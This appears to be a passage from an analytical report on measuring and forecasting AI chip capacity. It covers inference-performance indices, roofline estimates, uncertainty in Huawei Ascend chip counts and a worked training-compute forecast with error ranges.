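Arithmetic speed also becomes a less reliable guide to inference performance over time, because newer systems have improved in memory and interconnect as well as arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is why Li introduced the Inference Performance Index in November. They add that gains in inference can be much larger than arithmetic speed suggests.

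The Index estimates how much inference each chip can do on a given workload and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads in the model, but only 2.5 times its peak 8-bit performance. Because the links between chips also affect capacity, Blackwell Ultra scores about 1.9 times as high per chip in a 72-chip rack as in an eight-chip server, and H100-equivalents would show almost none of that difference.

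Epoch AI's earlier inference model, from May 2026, shows how such an estimate works. It is a version of the roofline model. The example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a GB200 NVL72 rack. Users send prompts of 8,000 tokens, get answers of 1,000 tokens, and need at least 35 tokens per second. For a batch of B users:

- Processing the prompts takes about 1 × B milliseconds of arithmetic.
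- Writing the answers takes about 0.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic.
- Each new token requires reading 500 GB of weights. At 576 TB per second that takes 0.87 milliseconds, or about 870 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens.
- Reading the users' caches adds about 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The rack can process one batch's prompts while it generates another batch's answers, so the total time is the larger of 1.5 × B and 870 + 0.5 × B. The two are equal at about 870 users, where the limit changes from memory to arithmetic.

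Using data-sheet speeds and assuming speculative decoding, Epoch AI estimated that each rack would produce about 640,000 output tokens per second. It then fitted the model to 111 InferenceX tests of Kimi K2.5, the previous version. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second, so the data-sheet estimate was 1.6 times the corrected one.

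The workload made a much bigger difference than the correction. Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, if they did nothing but run this model:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Making prompts 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40, so an estimate of how many tokens the world can produce means little without the prompt length.

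All 111 tests used NVIDIA GPUs, so the fitted values of 65% and 30% may not hold for a TPU or an Ascend. The 30% bandwidth figure also reflects time spent on communication between chips, because the fitted model has no separate term for it. The leading companies don't publish the designs of their AI models, which may need more or less memory than Kimi.

InferenceX offers a rough check on the Index's 25x figure. On DeepSeek R1, Blackwell's measured gain over the H100 was about 15x per chip at 40 tokens per second per user and up to 55x at 75 tokens per second. A 25x gain is therefore plausible at some speed between those two, but a single figure per chip can't be right for every service.

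### Why inference capacity grew faster

In Li's figures, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6x in a year and 8-bit compute grew 2.6x, so capacity per 8-bit operation rose 4.6 / 2.6 = 1.8x. Using 8-bit compute to track the supply of inference would have missed almost half of the growth.

Extending that extra 1.8x for years would be a mistake. By the Index, each 8-bit operation on a GB300 is worth ten on an H100 (25 / 2.5). If the world had only these two systems, and GB300s' share of its 8-bit operations rose from 30% to 62% (invented figures), average capacity per operation would rise from 3.7 to 6.6 times that of an H100, or by 1.8x. Even if every remaining H100 then disappeared, the average would rise only to 10, a further 1.5x. After that, the two measures would grow at the same rate until a better system arrived. Vera Rubin may well be such a system, but a forecaster should estimate its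 effect separately.

The 4.6x growth rate is the better guide to how many coding agents the world's chips can serve. Training depends more on arithmetic, so growth in training capacity should be closer to 2.6x.

The choice of period can matter even more than the choice of unit. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. In May, Epoch AI used a similar rate, 3.4x, to project the supply of tokens through 2032. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown about 6x. That surge still lifts the growth rate of total capacity, but if sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate. Over six years, growth of 3.4x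 a year produces 6.3 times as much capacity as growth of 2.5x, a far larger difference than any plausible error in utilisation would cause.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Forecasters have the least information about Chinese chips. Huawei's specifications vary between sources, its sales are uncertain, and InferenceX doesn't cover its chips.

A simulation by You and colleagues handles the first two problems. It draws each chip's speed from the range of published figures and the number of chips from another range. For the 910C, the published speeds span only 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. About 460,000 of them come from the 910C.

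That interval looks too narrow, because the sources disagree widely about the number of chips:

| Source for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues' best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most about 160,000 |

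The last three totals apply the middle of You and colleagues' speed ranges to the other sources' counts. Bernstein's count falls outside the interval, and so does the Commerce Department's, even if every chip was a 910C. You and colleagues prefer SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is far more detailed and because they suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China. But the interval is reliable only if they are right to prefer that estimate.

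It also leaves out utilisation. If Ascends reach half the share of their peak speed that H100s reach, 530,000 H100-equivalents deliver as much compute as 265,000 H100s. The ratio could also be higher than a half, or even above 1, since a chip with a lower peak is often easier to keep busy, as NVIDIA's H20 was. Without an independent test, a forecaster can't narrow this down much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply speed per chip by the number of chips and expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much compute as NVIDIA. They note that Huawei also plans to improve its software, which determines how much of the hardware customers use.

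Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated that it has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI equipment and roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

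A power figure converts to computing capacity in two steps. Suppose each Ascend 910C draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment (an invented figure). Then 286 megawatts can run 143,000 chips, and at 0.78 H100s each, they are equivalent to about 112,000 H100s. If each chip draws 2.5 kilowatts, the total falls by a fifth. It falls further if part of the site's power goes to other work. Cottier and Bye infer that much of the site is for AI because Huawei mentions servers designed for training and running large models in its documents, though the campus probably has other users.

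If Horinger's chips reach only 60% of the utilisation of those in Colossus 2, its compute falls from 7% to about 4% of Colossus 2's. For Horinger to reach 10%, its chips would need 1.4 times the utilisation of those in Colossus 2. So the finding that Colossus 2 is more than ten times as large probably holds, even though nobody has published a good test of Horinger's chips. Such a test would be needed to support a claim that Horinger has 7% rather than 5%.

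### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants to know how much training computation $1 billion of chips bought at the end of 2028 will do in 100 days. The first formula requires peak performance, utilisation and running time, and each uncertain input should have a range.

If the GB300's speed is measured in 8-bit arithmetic, a dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought 1.9 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on H100s at $26,000 each. At that rate, $1 billion bought about 73,500 H100-equivalents, or 145 exaflops. Growth of 40% a year multiplies this by 2.7 over three years, to 400 exaflops. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate implies an error of up to about 1.35x by then, but the data include only one big change of chip generation, so a margin of 1.5x in either direction is safer.

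**Utilisation.** The buyer will be using new chips with young software. Assume 30% in the first months, with a range of 20% to 45%.

If software improvements make the chips 1.3 times as fast before the run starts, utilisation reaches 39%. The range for this speedup is about 1.1 to 1.6 times.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 400 exaflops | 270–600 | 1.5 |
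| Utilisation at launch | 30% | 20–45% | 1.5 |
| Software gain before the run | 1.3x | 1.1–1.6x | 1.2 |

The central estimate is

400 exaflops × 0.30 × 1.3 × 8.64 million seconds = 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

Multiplying the three error factors gives 2.7, but that would assume that every input is at its worst at once. If the errors are independent and roughly normal in their logarithms, the logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

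combined factor = exp(√(ln²1.5 + ln²1.5 + ln²1.2)) = 1.8

The 90% range is therefore about 0.7 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The errors in peak and utilisation may not be independent. If manufacturers raise the peak faster than expected, programmers will probably find it harder to keep the chips busy, so a high peak tends to come with low utilisation. A correlation of −0.5 between the two errors reduces the combined factor to about 1.6 and narrows the range to 0.9 to 2.1 × 10²⁷.

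A forecaster can easily count software progress twice. The 30% is a utilisation for new software, so it makes sense to multiply it by later gains. A figure of 39%, measured on a chip after programmers have had a year to tune their software for it, already includes those gains. Multiplying by 1.3 again would give 51% and overstate the result by 30%.

A forecast that extends the growth in tokens per dollar from benchmark results of different years also needs neither the utilisation row nor the software row, because each result already reflects the chip and the software of its time.

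Improved training methods let developers reach the same quality with fewer operations, but they don't change how many operations the chips can perform in a given time. A forecast of the finished model's quality should include a factor for these methods, provided the factor excludes programs that only run the same operations faster.
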